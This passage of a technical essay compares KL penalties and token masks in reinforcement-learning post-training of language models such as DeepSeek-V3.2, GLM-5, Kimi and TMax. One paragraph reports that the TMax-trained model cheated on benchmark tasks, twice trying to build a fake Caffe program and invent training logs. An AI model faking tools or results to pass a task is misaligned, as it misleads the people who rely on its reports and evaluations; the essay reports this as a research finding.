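For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek kept GRPO and its KL term but replaced plain k3 with the weighted form. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes the change to the problem shown in the lower rows of the table. When a sampled token has become much less likely under the policy than under the reference, plain k3 gives it an unbounded weight. This makes the updates noisy, and DeepSeek argues that they accumulate, lower the quality of later samples and make training unstable.

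At DeepSeek-R1's coefficient of 0.001, plain k3 adds about 1 to the advantage of the token in the last row, as much as a response gains by scoring one standard deviation above its group. The weighted form adds only 0.000007. These numbers support DeepSeek's argument for the correction, but DeepSeek offers no comparison between runs, so it is unclear how much stability the correction added.

DeepSeek also says that the weight makes the gradient unbiased. This is true for each token considered separately, given the text before it, but the penalty still ignores how a token affects the divergence of later tokens, as the penalty in *DeepSeekMath* did.

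The correction changes how strongly a given β penalizes the policy. When a token has become ten times as likely as under the reference, the multiplier on a fresh sample rises from 0.90 to 2.30, so the penalty is more than twice as strong. The penalty is weaker for tokens that the policy is making less likely. In the table's example, the pull back towards the reference is strongest when the probability has fallen to 37% of its original value, and fades as the probability falls further. A team that relied on plain k3 to preserve the reference's rarer behavior would lose most of that protection, although plain k3 provided it mainly through occasional very large updates. A coefficient tuned for plain k3 therefore needs retuning.

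DeepSeek found that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics. It lists no coefficients with this advice. The mathematics finding agrees with the direct comparisons on Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork-OR1. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3.2 on reasoning, agent tasks and general helpfulness in a single stage, so the differences between domains imply that a mixed run may need several coefficients at once.

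The type of reward probably explains part of the difference between domains. Reasoning and agent tasks used rule-based outcome rewards, while general tasks used a reward model with separate criteria for each prompt, so a strong penalty is easier to justify for general tasks. DeepSeek doesn't say which domains needed one. It also gave reasoning and agent tasks separate rewards for keeping to one language and limiting length, so the KL penalty wasn't needed for either.

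### GLM-5: no penalty, then distillation

GLM-5's training for reasoning combined GRPO with IcePop, which masks tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the training and generation software. The GLM-5 team removed the KL term from the original IcePop objective "to accelerate RL improvement", but reported no measurement of the speedup. Training covered mathematics, science, code and problems that require tools, with 32 responses per prompt. The samples were fresh at this stage, so the difference in software was the main source of off-policy error.

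The absence of a penalty is only part of the story, because GLM-5's last training stage does nothing but reduce a KL divergence. The team noted that training for one goal after another can gradually damage skills learned earlier. To recover them, it took the final checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers and had the model answer prompts from the data those teachers had trained on. Each token's advantage was

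log (π_teacher/π)

which the software treated as a constant. This is k1 in the reward with the sign reversed, the teacher in place of the reference and no other reward. The policy gradient therefore reduces KL(π‖π_teacher) token by token, as an infinitely large β would. Because the teacher scores every token, one response per prompt is enough, and the team used 1,024 prompts per batch.

Distillation at the end has a clear advantage over a penalty during training, because GLM-5's policy could first move freely and the team then trained it to match each teacher only on the kind of prompt that teacher was good at. But this protects only the skills that the distillation prompts cover, and the teachers trained with reinforcement learning could pass on any faults they had learned. The stage also weakens GLM-5 as evidence that a KL penalty is unnecessary, since the team added it to counter the risk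 of forgetting.

Moonshot AI used a similar sequence for its 2026 model. Research notes on *Kimi K3* list supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning to train nine expert models for different domains and levels of effort, and finally distillation from several teachers on the model's own samples. This outline doesn't show whether the experts were trained with a KL penalty.

Moonshot's earlier models, Kimi K1.5 and K2, had a related term. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (November 2026), both kept the log ratio between the policy and a reference in their objective, and updated the reference during training. The paper proves that an algorithm of this kind can get arbitrarily close to the best achievable reward, and the proof depends on those updates. The algorithm it analyzes uses plain gradient descent instead of K2's Muon optimizer, and estimates the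 average reward from separate responses. On this evidence, the Kimi models are better examples of training with a moving reference than of training without one.

### TMax: less collapse, but less reward

In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe an open recipe for training agents to do tasks in a computer's terminal, such as debugging programs and processing data. They trained Qwen models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each attempt could run to 64 commands and 65,536 tokens, and generation could lag up to four steps behind training. They extended open-instruct, the codebase that Lambert cites for its fixed β of 0.05, but set β to zero.

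Ivison and colleagues' runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but led to lower reward overall than training without one. They report this in a single sentence, without the coefficient or the reward curves, so it is impossible to tell how much the penalty lowered reward or whether a smaller coefficient would have kept most of the benefit. The stabilizing effect agrees with Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs, where a β of 0.005 prevented instability.

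Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how long a run has to last. Ivison and colleagues trained for 500 steps, tested a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the best one. If a run collapses at step 350, they still have the checkpoint from step 300, so they lose only the rest of the run. Faster improvement therefore matters more to them than a milder decline. They also believe that longer runs would produce significantly better models. If so, the penalty could be worth using in a run of 5,000 steps even if it doesn't seem worth using in one of 500.

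Instability also increased after 10 turns, where a turn is one message from the model, usually containing a command. It didn't appear in pilot runs with fewer than 5 turns, but terminal tasks often need more than 20. One reason may be that each turn is another chance to produce a badly mismatched token. If that chance were 2% per turn, about 10% of five-turn attempts would contain one, compared with 33% of twenty-turn attempts. Attempts with more turns also take longer, so more of their text comes from outdated weights. But tasks with more turns are usually harder and longer, and the pilot runs can't separate these causes.

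Differences between the generation and training software don't fully explain the collapses. With Qwen 3.5, the log probabilities from the two sometimes differed sharply, and computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision greatly reduced these spikes. The older Qwen 3 8B had no such spikes even without this change, but its training was unstable in similar ways.

Training without a penalty did not visibly damage related skills. The 9-billion-parameter model improved from 44.0% to 53.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and from 73.3% to 91.1% on competition mathematics, although training targeted neither. Both tests are close to the training tasks, so these results are weak evidence about skills such as writing or conversation.

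In a light check of the trained model's benchmark attempts, Ivison and colleagues found cheating that the original model hadn't shown. The trained model twice tried to create a fake version of the program Caffe and invent training logs when asked to train an image classifier with it. The graders gave these attempts no credit. There is no penalized model to compare with, but a small penalty probably wouldn't have prevented such behavior, because a few unusual decisions add little to the KL of a long attempt.

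### Limiting the gap to the sampling policy

These recipes all limit a different distance, the one between the policy being trained and the policy that generated the samples. The idea goes back to PPO, and Schulman and colleagues tried a KL penalty for this in 2017. Recent methods mostly use a mask instead, which removes a token from the update when the two policies give it probabilities that differ too much.

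IcePop compares the probabilities that the training software and the generation software assign to a token under the same weights. GLM-5 divides the training probability by the generation probability. If the ratio is between 0.5 and 2, it multiplies the token's update by the ratio; otherwise, it drops the token. In the GLM-5 formula, β is the upper bound on this ratio, so "β = 2" in its list of settings is not a KL coefficient.

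For agent tasks, where one attempt can span several versions of the model's weights, the GLM-5 team compares the current policy directly with the token probabilities recorded during generation, which avoids storing every old version. The team masks any token whose ratio of current to recorded probability falls outside a band around 1, whereas PPO's clip removes the gradient only if the update would push the ratio further from 1. The team also discards an attempt if its oldest part comes from weights too many versions behind.

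TMax uses divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), which looks at the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio. It treats the vocabulary as having two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else. The total variation distance between the policies is then just the absolute difference in the token's probability, and TMax masks the token if this exceeds 0.1. The two rules can disagree about the same token:

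| Probability in generation | Probability in training | Ratio | Ratio between 0.5 and 2 | Difference of at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3 | Masked | Kept |
| 40% | 10% | 0.25 | Masked | Masked |
| 50% | 55% | 1.1 | Kept | Kept |
| 90% | 75% | 0.83 | Kept | Masked |

A rule based on ratios discards rare tokens whose probabilities have barely changed in absolute terms, but accepts large changes in common ones. In TMax's comparison, reward collapsed less with DPPO than with GRPO, which used an ordinary ratio clip. Sampling 32 responses per prompt instead of 8 also made training steadier.

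DeepSeek-V3.2 masks a whole response, dropping it from the reward part of the update, if its advantage is negative and the average of log(π_old/π) over its tokens is above a threshold. PPO's clip already stops the update from pushing down tokens that have become much less likely, but without the mask, the other tokens in the same response would still be pushed down. The mask does not apply to the KL term, so a dropped response still pulls the policy towards the reference.

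Like PPO's clip, these masks don't limit how far the policy ends up from its starting model. In the two-response example, rounds that each raise B's probability by nine percentage points would never reach DPPO's threshold of 0.1, yet nine of them would take B from 10% to 91%. A mask can cancel an update, but it never pulls the policy back towards readable text or a skill it is losing. The masks also don't stop a policy from learning to exploit its reward if the samples are fresh.

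A reference penalty is an equally poor substitute for a mask. The penalty is zero at the first step of training, when the generation software may already be producing probabilities that differ from the training software's. A penalty that keeps the policy from changing quickly also keeps old samples closer to current ones, which may be how it made TMax's collapses less severe. But it slows all learning, including the part that raises the reward, whereas a mask removes only the tokens where the two policies disagree.
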